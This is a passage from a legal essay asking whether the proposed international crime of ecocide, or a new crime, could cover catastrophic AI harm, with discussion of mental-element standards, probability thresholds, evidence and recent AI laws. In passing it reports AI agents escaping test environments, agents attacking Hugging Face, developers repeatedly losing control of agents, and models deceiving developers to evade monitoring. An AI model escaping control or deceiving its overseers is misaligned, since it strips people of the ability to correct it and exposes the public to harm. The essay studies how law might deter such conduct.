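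The Panel thought Article 30 too narrow for ecocide because it would miss people who knew that terrible damage was highly likely but not certain. It therefore proposed a standard of recklessness or *dolus eventualis*, a similar concept from continental European law, and required awareness of a substantial likelihood of such damage. It argued that the harm thresholds were already so high that only people with serious guilt would be convicted.

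Kevin Jon Heller argued in *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of "Ecocide" (That Isn't)*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that the Panel's definition refers to acts committed "with knowledge" but describes recklessness. According to Heller, the drafters of the Rome Statute overwhelmingly opposed recklessness because they thought it too low a standard for such serious crimes. They allowed it only for the use of child soldiers and for commanders who fail to control their troops. He suspects that the Panel chose the word "knowledge" to make the lower standard less visible. He wrote that states would not be fooled, so the Panel should have argued openly for a third exception.

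Heller is right that "knowledge" is the wrong label, but his objection does not defeat the "substantial likelihood" standard. His own redraft keeps it and only replaces "knowledge" with "awareness". The case for an exception to Article 30 is also stronger for AI than for most pollution. The operator of a leaking waste dam often knows what will happen if he does nothing, but hardly any developer would be nearly certain that releasing a model would cause a catastrophe. A crime based on Article 30 would therefore apply to almost no developers.

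Heller also points out that recklessness and *dolus eventualis* differ. Recklessness requires only knowing of the risk and taking it without justification, while *dolus eventualis* also requires some acceptance of the result. A chief executive who thinks her model might kill millions, but spends a fifth of her budget on safeguards and sincerely believes they will work, could be reckless without having accepted the deaths. The Panel named both standards and did not choose between them.

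Finally, Heller reads the words "reckless disregard" in the definition of "wanton" as a second mental element. The prosecution would then have to show that the accused was aware both that the damage was likely and that it would be out of proportion to the benefits. He thinks that would be nearly impossible to prove, and he suggests asking instead what a reasonable person would have known.

### The Blaškić judgment

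The Panel did not say what makes a likelihood "substantial". Gillett calls this a missed opportunity, because the UN's war crimes tribunals had already developed the phrase. He points to the case of Tihomir Blaškić, who commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia in 1993, when soldiers there massacred Muslim villagers. Blaškić's trial judges held that a commander was guilty of ordering a crime if he knew his order carried a risk of crimes and accepted that risk.

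The ICTY's appeals judges rejected this in 2004. They held that awareness of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough, because there is always some risk that soldiers will commit crimes, so every commander who gave an order would be guilty. They compared several national laws. The Model Penal Code, an American template for state legislatures, requires a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable. Australia's High Court allows a murder conviction of someone who did not mean to kill or seriously injure anyone only if they knew that death or serious injury was probable. German courts ask whether the accused saw the result as possible and not completely remote, and came to terms with it. The appeals judges settled on awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that soldiers would commit a crime in carrying out the order, and said that anyone who gave an order with that awareness had accepted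 the crime.

Under the judgment's standard, a developer could not be guilty just for knowing that something might go wrong. But the judgment gives no figure for the likelihood required, and the national laws it draws on range from "not completely remote" to "probable", which could mean anything from a few per cent to more than half.

The Blaškić case also concerned crimes that had already happened. The judges had to decide what Blaškić knew about a danger that had proved real. The trial judges held against him, among other things, that he knew there were criminals in the military police he sent into action. In an endangerment case nothing may have happened yet, so the court has to decide both what the accused believed and whether the danger was real.

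### One, ten and forty per cent

If a developer estimates a 1 per cent chance that releasing a new model will kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths is 10 million, roughly the population of Portugal. At 10 per cent it is 100 million, more than died in the Second World War, and at 40 per cent, 400 million.

A court could give "substantial" a fixed meaning, whatever the size of the harm. If it chose 25 per cent, only the developer with the 40 per cent estimate would be guilty, and if it chose "more likely than not", none would be. Everyone would then know what the word meant. But under the 25 per cent threshold, a company could knowingly take a 10 per cent chance of killing a billion people without meeting the test, while the owner of a dam with a 30 per cent chance of drowning 1,000 people would meet it.

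Alternatively, the required likelihood could fall as the stakes rise. Suppose a 25 per cent chance is enough for the dam with 1,000 people below it. A gentle rule might halve the required chance each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. A steep rule would keep the expected number of deaths constant at 250 (25 per cent of 1,000).

| Rule | 1,000 deaths | 300,000 deaths | 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
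| Fixed | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Halves with each tenfold rise in deaths | 25% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Constant expected deaths | 25% | 0.08% | 0.000025% |

All three developers would meet the test under both sliding rules, and so would many other people. Under the steep rule, a one-in-four-million chance of a billion deaths is enough, and it is hard to see how a virologist, a company that sells synthetic DNA or someone who writes a microbiology textbook could be sure of staying below that. The gentle rule is more reasonable, but there is no principled reason to halve the figure rather than divide it by three, and people would have to guess the size of the possible disaster to work out what the law allowed. Article 22 requires judges to construe crimes strictly, so they would probably choose a fixed meaning.

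The fixed meaning is less lenient than it looks, though, because the prosecution has to prove a substantial likelihood only of damage that meets the harm thresholds, and those are far below a billion deaths. A developer who puts the chance of a billion deaths at 1 per cent may well put the chance of an accident that kills 20,000 at 30 per cent. The prosecutor could then base her case on the smaller disaster.

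The result also depends on the period over which a court measures the risk, which the definition does not specify. If the escaped system had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance would be about 10 per cent over five years and about 45 per cent over 30 years. The system would therefore meet a 25 per cent threshold over 30 years but not over five.

The risks of separate releases also add up. If a company releases twelve models over several years and each has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 31 per cent. Because the definition covers cumulative acts, a court could consider the twelve releases together. But if ten rival companies each release one model with a 4 per cent chance, the combined chance is about 34 per cent, and no single person is responsible for more than 4 per cent.

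### When nobody knows the number

Writing about climate change in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, the philosopher Henry Shue (2015) argues that if three conditions hold, people should act to prevent a disaster without asking how probable it is. The possible losses must be massive, prevention must not cost too much, and the likelihood must pass a minimum, which it does if scientists understand the mechanism well and can see the conditions for it accumulating. He stresses that an unknown probability is not necessarily a small one.

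His example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the UN's climate panel did not think it likely to collapse this century. Studies published in 2014 found that its collapse had already become irreversible, though it would probably take 200 or 300 years. The last chance to prevent it had passed before most people noticed. Similarly, an escaped AI system could copy itself so widely that by the time anyone noticed, it was too late to delete it.

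Shue calls the requirement of a minimum likelihood his "anti-paranoia requirement", and it addresses the weakness of the steep rule. Under it, a textbook author need not worry about a one-in-four-million chance of catastrophe if nobody can describe how the book would lead to one.

The pathogen case could pass Shue's test, because biologists understand how epidemics spread and the developer's own tests show that the model helps people make pathogens. A substantial likelihood of losing control of AI would be harder to prove. In 2017 McKinnon, who uses Shue's test in her own proposal, listed AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory than for global warming. The mechanism is still disputed, but there is now more evidence that the conditions for loss of control are accumulating, including cases of AI agents getting out of their test environments.

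Shue is arguing about when people ought to prevent a disaster, whereas a criminal court decides whom to punish. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) is also about prevention. It accepts that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but argues that states still have a duty to regulate AI under the precautionary principle, by which a lack of certainty does not excuse delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. A government following that principle should act when it is in doubt, but a criminal court that has a reasonable doubt must acquit. Shue's conditions would work better as a reason to pass a law than as a way for judges to interpret "substantial likelihood".

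### Evidence without a precedent

The Panel's commentary says that a substantial likelihood of damage "must exist", and the definition requires the accused to know of it. A developer's belief that there is a 40 per cent chance of a billion deaths proves only the second part. If his estimate is absurd, he has created no danger, like a man who pours sugar into a reservoir believing it is poison. The prosecutor therefore needs evidence of the danger that does not depend on the developer's belief.

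Expert forecasts are the obvious evidence, but they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 12 per cent that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, gave about 2 per cent. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimates. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers the following year, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. More recently, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and David Krueger thinks a total loss of human power could be more likely than not.

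A defence lawyer would only have to show that the superforecasters might be right. She would have some difficulty because in 2022 they thought it very unlikely that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the AI experts underestimated that too, and misjudging the speed of progress doesn't prove that either group is wrong about the danger. A more serious problem for the prosecution is that these forecasts are about AI in general and don't estimate how much one company's model adds to the risk.

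A better approach is the one engineers use for accidents that have never happened, such as a meltdown in a new type of reactor. They divide the accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. In the pathogen case, a prosecutor might show a 50 per cent chance that a capable group would try to use the model, a 40 per cent chance that it would succeed with the model's help, and a 50 per cent chance that the pathogen would then spread widely. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each step has its own evidence. Past attempts include the failed anthrax attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1993. Trials can compare how far beginners get with and without the model, and epidemiologists can model the spread. The defence can dispute any of these figures, but the court would have specific estimates to examine.

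For an escaped system the steps are less clear, so a prosecutor would rely on near misses, of which there are now many. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026, and OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

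The absence of a catastrophe in any of these escapes is only weak evidence for the defence. Eighty independent trials without a disaster would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance per trial is below about 4 per cent. A company that kept having escapes at that rate could not call the danger negligible. The escapes were also not independent, and later models will be more capable than the ones that escaped, so the record may be poor evidence of either the danger or the safety of the next model.

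McKinnon avoids some of this difficulty by comparing endangerment to drunk driving. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a particular driver was likely to kill someone, only that he was over the limit, and lawmakers set the limit by studying how many deaths drivers cause at each blood alcohol level. For AI, there are no deaths from which to calculate a limit. Lawmakers could still ban conduct, such as training a highly capable model on computers with internet access, if it seems too dangerous on other evidence. They would be relying on judgment, as they do with any new hazard, but a court would then only have to decide whether the defendant had done it.

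### What the companies' leaders have said

It may be easier to prove what the accused knew, because the heads of AI companies have talked about catastrophe in public for years. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups used these statements in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit is a civil case under California's law against unfair business practices, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove a crime. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), it alleges that the companies "knowingly" created technology that poses catastrophic risks.

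Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It cites Amodei's 25 per cent estimate, Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper that gives 2030 as a plausible date for AI as capable as people and says it could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites a stock market filing from that week in which Anthropic said the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

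These statements would be somewhat useful to an ICC prosecutor, because several of the speakers decide whether to release a model and could hardly claim that they had never considered an AI catastrophe.

But most of the quotations prove only awareness of a possibility, which the Blaškić judgment found insufficient. The insurance warning is about how large the harm could be, not how likely it is, and companies preparing to sell shares have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of. Altman's remark is eleven years old and came before OpenAI had built anything. The complaint also quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose concerns about superhuman AI include cyberattacks, biological harm and keeping it under human control, but he doesn't estimate the likelihood of a disaster in the quotation.

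Amodei's figure of 25 per cent is the most specific, and it is high. But it covers the risk from AI as a whole, whoever builds it, and a prosecutor would have to show what he thought his own company's acts were likely to cause. If Amodei believed, for example, that the risk was 25 per cent without Anthropic and 24 per cent with it, he would think his company reduced the danger. Anthropic has long defended its work in roughly this way, arguing that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. Even a prosecutor who doubted that argument would have to prove that Amodei doubted it too.

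Internal evidence would be much stronger. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If an executive received such a warning about a particular model, with test results to support it, and released the model the next day, his public interviews would hardly matter. The pathogen case involves this kind of evidence, because the developer had tested the model and knew what it could do.

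### Would the law reward silence?

If a developer's guilt depends on what it knew, its safest course may be to avoid finding out. A company that never tests whether its model can help make pathogens has no damaging results in its files, and a chief executive who never mentions catastrophe leaves no statements for a prosecutor to quote. Amodei's frankness about the risk would count against him, while a rival who privately thought the risk was 60 per cent would be safe. McKinnon concedes that her proposal might lead very rich and powerful people to hide what they were doing, which could make extinction more likely than it would be without the law. She accepts that this would be an argument for leaving the law as it is.

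Testing alone would not make anyone guilty, however. A developer who finds that a model is dangerous, then holds it back or fixes the problem before release, has committed no crime. Only developers who would release the model whatever the tests found have a legal reason to avoid testing, and they are the people the law is meant to deter.

That reply is weaker if the required likelihood falls as the stakes rise. Suppose a careful developer finds a 6 per cent chance of an accident that might kill a billion people, spends a year on safeguards, reduces the chance to 1 per cent and records all this. Under the gentle rule, prosecutors could use her notes to convict her. Under a fixed threshold of 25 per cent they could not, so she could record her doubts honestly. The concealment problem is therefore a good argument for a fixed and fairly high threshold, even though some people who take very dangerous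 risks would go unpunished.

In many countries, courts also treat someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if he knew, so a man paid $5,000 to carry a sealed suitcase over a border can't defend himself by saying he never opened it. The ICC is less certain to do this, since Article 30 requires actual awareness. The commentary on Vanuatu's draft says that "wanton" covers people who kept themselves ignorant, but that applies to weighing the damage against the benefits, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that the accused knew of the likelihood of damage.

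A more reliable answer is to make testing compulsory. The EU's AI Act already requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents. Under such rules, a developer who skipped the tests or hid an incident it had to report would be breaking the law. Regulators could also protect people who report problems early. Pilots in the United States who report a safety violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it was deliberate or led to an accident. A similar rule for AI could let a company report a model's escape without giving evidence to prosecutors, provided that it stopped the model.

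Companies already have reasons to hide problems, even without a new criminal offence. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its incidents with mostly public information and redacted documents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In that case the threat was a civil penalty. The threat of prison would be a stronger reason to stay silent, but it would also give employees who knew about a danger a stronger reason to speak up before they became accomplices.

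## Could the ecocide text be redrafted to cover AI?

The 2021 definition does not cover the escaped system or the infrastructure failure, and it probably doesn't cover the pathogen case either, mainly because it requires "damage to the environment". A drafter could widen that phrase, widen it and add minimum figures, or keep it and cover only AI harm that occurs through the natural environment. The three amendments below illustrate these choices, and no government has proposed them. Each would change Article 8 ter, where paragraph 1 states the crime and paragraph 2 defines its terms.

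### Illustration A: a wider protected object

A redraft could insert "or to human life or essential systems" after "damage to the environment" in paragraph 1 and after "any element of the environment" in the definition of "severe" in paragraph 2(b). In the definition of "long-term" in paragraph 2(d), it could insert "or, for essential systems, through repair" after "natural recovery". A new paragraph 2(f) could define "essential systems" as "the systems by which people obtain food, water, energy, medical care and money, communicate, and govern themselves".

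Judges would no longer have to decide whether people belong to the biosphere, because the text would list human life separately. The words about repair apply only to things people have built. If they applied to nature too, an oil company could argue that a spill was short-term because its contractors would clean the beaches.

The pathogen case would now easily meet the harm thresholds, though the prosecutor would still have to prove the other parts of the crime. The infrastructure failure would also meet the thresholds, because power and payments are essential systems.

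An escaped AI system would meet the harm thresholds if it had taken over something like a power grid. If it sits idle, the prosecutor has to prove a substantial likelihood that it will later harm people or essential systems.

### Wars, pandemics and bank failures

A definition this wide would also cover many disasters unrelated to AI, most obviously in war. Suppose a general defending his country destroys a power station that supplies both the invading army and a city of 400,000 people. Under the law of war, he must weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. Under Illustration A, a court applying the "wanton" test would weigh that harm against "social and economic benefits". Stopping an army is not clearly a social or economic benefit, so an attack that the law of war allows could be ecocide.

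Drafters could answer this by excluding armed conflict from the new part of the definition and relying on existing war crimes to cover wartime harm to people. But that would also exclude AI weapons, and a war crime usually requires more than recklessness. So a commander who released a badly tested AI weapon that destroyed a city's water supply might not be liable under either law.

Pandemics raise a different problem. The Panel's "acts" include omissions, so the wider text could make a slow response a crime. A health minister who keeps schools and airports open for two months after advisers warn that the delay will lead to 20,000 deaths knows that severe and widespread harm is likely. In 2021 a Brazilian Senate inquiry recommended charging President Jair Bolsonaro with crimes against humanity over his handling of Covid-19. The ICC has not charged him, but under the wider text a prosecutor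 would not need to show an attack on civilians, the hardest part of that accusation to prove.

The redrafted text would also cover the bank directors who lent recklessly and hid the losses from their regulator, because banks are part of the system by which people obtain money.

The best reply is that the "wanton" test protects people who make hard choices honestly, such as a minister who keeps schools open for children's education, unless the expected deaths are clearly excessive compared with the benefits. But the benefits would not protect her if she had broken a consultation rule in the process. A drafter could fix this by counting only breaches of laws meant to prevent the harm in question. That would protect the minister but not the bank directors, since banking rules exist largely to prevent collapses.

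The ICC's power to turn down cases that are not grave enough would not help the directors either, because their crisis is plainly grave. It also gives little guidance to a minister who wants to know today whether her decision is a crime. Recent AI laws avoid the problem more simply by listing the kinds of conduct that count.

### How AI laws define a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits,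 without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

New York copied this definition almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the state's original RAISE Act. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two states have the same exclusions, including information already publicly available in a similar form and lawful federal government activity.

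The casualty threshold was negotiated. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft has "more than 100 people", and New York's original Act also used 100, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Both states settled on more than 50 and kept the $1 billion threshold.

The pathogen case would fit these laws, unless the model had only repeated what anyone could find in a library. The infrastructure failure far exceeds both figures but might not fit. Faulty agents that shut down a payment system by mistake have not obviously committed a cyberattack or a theft, and if they were just badly designed, they have not evaded anyone's control. Listing the conduct covered therefore excludes the banks, but it can also exclude an AI disaster that costs $60 billion.

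The escaped system could pose a catastrophic risk under both laws before it hurt anyone. The duty to report is narrower, because a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without causing either. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an analysis by the legal researchers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which found that OpenAI arguably had no duty under the new state laws to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face.

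The EU's AI Act uses lower thresholds for incidents and puts its figures elsewhere. It defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction that directly or indirectly causes even one death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Without the 400 deaths, the infrastructure failure would probably still count as serious harm to property, though it might not count as an irreversible disruption because engineers reversed it.

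The same Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or society as a whole and could spread at scale. This wording is open, much like the Panel's, and the Act's figures apply to the models rather than to harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can also consider factors such as how autonomous the model is and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Kierans and colleagues still find it unclear when most of these criteria would lead the European Commission to classify a model as risky.

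In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that has no casualty figure. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by whether a system could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, described as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and breaking the ban recklessly would be a crime.

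This would make the escaped-system case easy to prosecute if the system had any of the traits, because nobody would need to estimate the chance of a disaster. But when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. A critic in Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw products that leading companies now sell. A national legislature may decide that this is worth it, but it would be strange for the ICC to treat owning a widely used product as a crime of the same rank as genocide.

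### Illustration B: a wider object with minimum figures

> This draft makes the changes in Illustration A and adds to paragraph 2(b): "Damage to human life or essential systems is severe only if it involves the deaths of at least 10,000 people or economic losses of at least $100 billion."

The figures are much higher than those in the American state laws because those laws serve a different purpose. California uses 50 casualties and $1 billion to decide when a company must plan and report, and it punishes failures with civil penalties. An international crime with a $1 billion floor could cover a mistake like the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, if the engineers had ignored clear warnings. That update crashed about 8.5 million computers, and an insurance firm estimated the losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The floors in Illustration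 B apply only to people and essential systems. If they applied to nature, killing the last rhinos of a species would no longer count as severe.

The pathogen case is covered because it causes 30 times the required deaths. The escaped system is covered only if the prosecutor can show a substantial likelihood that it will do harm above one of the floors. The infrastructure failure, which kills 400 people and costs $60 billion, falls below both floors. The bank directors are still covered because their crisis costs $200 billion. Lowering the financial floor to $50 billion would cover the infrastructure failure but would not exclude the bank directors, so no figure gives the result a drafter concerned with AI would want.

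Figures make the law more certain in one way, since lawyers could argue for years about what "a large number of human beings" means. But in an endangerment offence the prosecutor has to prove what the developer expected, which may be hard to match to a figure. Suppose the developer in the pathogen case had a memo estimating a 30 per cent chance that misuse of the model would kill more than 1,000 people and a 20 per cent chance that it would kill more than 10,000. If judges treat 25 per cent as "substantial", the developer escapes liability under Illustration B, even though 300,000 people then die. Under Illustration A, the prosecutor could rely on the 30 per cent estimate.

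The usual objection to numerical thresholds, that people will stay just below them, is weaker for AI than for pollution. A factory can measure its waste and stop at 99 tonnes, but someone who releases a dangerous model cannot control whether the resulting epidemic kills 9,999 people or 10,000. Evasion is much easier when a law sets its threshold by the model instead of the harm. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a company could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ and probably lose very little capability. The total does include later fine-tuning, which closes one loophole.

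The condition that harm come from a single incident leaves another gap. If a model helped 30 different poisoners kill 40 people each, 1,200 people would die, but no incident would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths. Illustration B has no such condition, and the Panel already reads "acts" to include cumulative ones, so an ICC prosecutor could add the poisonings together if the same people kept supplying the model.

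Numerical thresholds fit badly with the other ICC crimes, none of which has a minimum number of victims. Under the Court's Elements of Crimes, a person can be guilty of genocide for killing a single member of a group, if they intend to destroy the group and the killing is part of a wider pattern of such acts. A numerical threshold would not protect small peoples in this way. For example, a pathogen that killed nine-tenths of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 inhabitants and nobody else would fall below the threshold for deaths, and Tuvalu's economy is far too small to reach the threshold for losses.

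There is still a case for a floor. Genocide is so grave because of the intent to destroy a group, whatever the number of deaths. A reckless developer has no such intent, so the gravity of the crime has to depend mostly on the size of the danger. A drafter might therefore keep the open words, add that damage above the floor is always severe, and leave judges to decide the cases below it. This would protect Tuvalu and give developers certainty about the worst cases, though borderline cases would remain as uncertain as under Illustration A.

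Proposals about AI have also often used open wording. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes a US bill that would have the Department of Energy test for loss of control, use in weapons, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which an AI hides its real aims. These categories are adequate as a list of things for officials to test, but a criminal court would need a threshold for each.

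### What if the promised benefits are enormous?

If the developer has broken no law, the "wanton" test weighs the likely damage against the expected benefits, and the benefits claimed for AI are very large. California's lawmakers list advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science as benefits of AI in the same Act that regulates its catastrophic risks. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposed the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Slabe points out that transporting nuclear waste serves a single purpose, so society loses little if the law deters some of it, while the uses of AI "are not bounded that way".

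Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. A developer who expected its model to bring a cure forward by one month could claim to save about 800,000 lives, more than twice the number who die in the pathogen case. If a court accepted that calculation, almost no release of an AI model would be wanton. The "clearly excessive" requirement makes conviction even harder, because any reasonable doubt about the size of the benefit helps the accused.

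The Panel adapted the test from the ICC's environmental war crime, which counts only a "concrete and direct" military advantage, but left those words out. Restoring them would help. The First Additional Protocol uses almost the same phrase in its rule on civilian casualties, and according to the Red Cross's commentary, that phrase excludes advantages that would appear only in the long term. The ICC's version is somewhat looser, but a judge could still use it to discount a cure that nobody has found yet.

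Which benefits judges count matters even more. Suppose the developer in the pathogen case could have spent six weeks removing the model's ability to help make pathogens. Releasing it unfixed then gains only six weeks' earlier access, since the eventual cure for cancer would come either way. Six weeks of a useful product could hardly outweigh 300,000 lives. The commentary on Vanuatu's draft Elements comes close to this idea in its condition about alternatives. A drafter could add to Article 8 ter that judges should count only the benefits gained by skipping reasonably available precautions.

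This would not solve the case of a model that nobody can make safe, where the only choice is whether to release it at all. Judges would have to weigh one disputed forecast against another, and they would probably acquit.

Slabe's proposal for national law avoids the weighing. A company would be guilty if its AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He models this on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. The ICC could not simply copy it, because the Court tries individuals and the Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. The prosecutor would have to prove that the precautions were unreasonable. Judges could still decide that more easily than what AI will be worth to humanity, because they can compare what a developer did with what its competitors did and what its own staff recommended.

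AI laws may also make the test unnecessary in many cases, because a breach of national law makes an act unlawful. California requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, so a company that released a model in breach of its plan could not defend itself by pointing to the benefits. This gives some companies an incentive to write vaguer plans that promise less, because these are harder to breach.

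### Illustration C: only harm that passes through nature

A new paragraph 3 could read: "Acts under paragraph 1 include developing, releasing or operating an artificial intelligence system. Those acts may cause damage even if the system, or another person using it, did the harm directly."

The amendment would still protect the environment as the Panel defined it, but it would settle whether a developer can be responsible for what others do with its model. If saboteurs use a model to break into a nuclear reactor's control system, the developer's lawyers will argue that the saboteurs caused the radioactive release. Under Illustration C, that argument would not be enough by itself to clear the developer, though the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer knew such an attack was substantially likely.

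Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the nuclear industry, where operators can be liable for harm done by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures. That is civil liability, which requires much less than a criminal conviction. A reactor operator also guards one site, while an AI developer may have millions of customers. The principle is still reasonable for a developer that ignored a specific warning.

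The three illustrations treat the harm in the test cases as follows.

| Case | Illustration A | Illustration B | Illustration C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Meets the thresholds | Meets them | Probably fails |
| Escaped system, idle | Only if serious harm to people, essential systems or nature is likely | Only if likely harm exceeds a floor, or is severe harm to nature | Only if severe harm to nature is likely |
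| Infrastructure failure | Meets them | Fails | Fails, unless pollution follows |

Illustration C would do the least to address concerns about AI, but it would be the easiest to adopt. Much of it restates what the Panel's words may already mean, so states could put it in the Court's Elements of Crimes. Changes to the Elements need a two-thirds vote of the member states but no ratification. But the Elements must stay consistent with the Statute, so they could clarify the meaning of "caused" but could not add human life to the definition of "environment".

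Mentioning AI at all is also risky, because a defence lawyer could argue that the drafters did not mean to cover suppliers of other technologies, such as a company that sells explosives to people it knows plan to blow up a dam. The word "include" weakens that argument, and a more general phrase like "any technology" would remove it.

### Would nature lose out?

Illustrations A and B are open to the objection that a wider crime would dilute the protection of nature. Gillett, who wants ecocide to protect nature for its own sake, warns against "overloading" the crime with the protection of human groups. He is writing about indigenous peoples, but his argument also applies to AI. Most of the Statute's crimes already protect people. Only one, a war crime, protects nature, and military need can override that protection.

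Illustration A would not narrow the legal definition of ecocide. The new words follow an "or", so a company that destroyed the reef around an uninhabited island would be as guilty as before. But a prosecutor with money for only one investigation would probably choose a case with human victims. Gillett thinks this kind of shift can happen without anyone intending it. He describes how institutions absorb a movement by adopting its language and dropping its aims, and he sees an early sign of this in the Panel's reference to "a large number of human beings".

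Widening what the crime protects beyond nature could also weaken the condemnation that the word "ecocide" carries. If the crime's main value is to mark the destruction of nature as one of the worst things a person can do, a first trial about a payment system would waste that value. Defenders of the wider text could reply that the word's Greek root means "home", which includes cities as well as forests, but this is unlikely to persuade people who have spent decades campaigning for rivers and whales.

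Steven Freeland, a legal scholar whom Gillett quotes, does not want states to extend the ICC's existing crimes to the environment, because that would "dilute the focus" on human rights. He would add only a modest war crime. The two scholars disagree about ecocide, but both think a crime works best when it protects one thing. If they are right, that is a reason to consider a separate crime for AI.

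Adding AI would also make the text harder to negotiate, because it would bring a new and very rich industry into the talks. Gillett reports that other scholars warn that governments and companies will try to weaken any definition during negotiations. There is a precedent in the International Law Commission's work of the 1990s, after which one of its members, Christian Tomuschat, complained that the final environmental provision had been "emasculated". Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada are all ICC members with AI companies they want to protect, so some might vote for the Panel's text and against Illustration A. Vanuatu, whose islands are losing land to the sea, has little reason to take that risk. Its supporters could sensibly insist on a vote on the Panel's text first and leave any wider object to a later amendment.

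## Would a separate crime against humanity's future fit better?

If widening ecocide could lose the Panel's text the votes it needs, drafters could leave that text alone and write a new crime to protect humanity's future. Scholars and campaigners have proposed at least three: postericide, omnicide and crimes against future generations. Existing crimes would miss a developer who knowingly takes a terrible risk, and without that gap a new crime would not be worth the trouble.

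### What the existing crimes miss

Genocide requires an intent to destroy "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". The developer in the pathogen case had no such intent. The group that used its model might have had it, for instance if it chose a virus that it believed would kill mostly one ethnic minority. The developer would still not be an accomplice, because the Rome Statute's rule on aiding a crime covers only people who help for the purpose of facilitating it. The broader rule on knowing contributions to a criminal group might catch a salesman who sold the group access after reading its manifesto, but it is unlikely to catch a company that released a model to everyone.

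Crimes against humanity don't require hatred of a group. Murder counts whoever the victims are, provided that it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and that a state or organisation has a policy of attacking them. Under the Court's Elements of Crimes, the organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack or, in exceptional cases, deliberately stand by in order to encourage it. An AI company is an organisation, but a policy of releasing products despite the risk of a massacre doesn't meet this requirement, because ignoring that risk isn't encouraging an attack.

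Most of the listed acts also require intent. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes the Statute's definition of extermination, which includes conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". The residual category of "other inhumane acts" covers only acts that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury.

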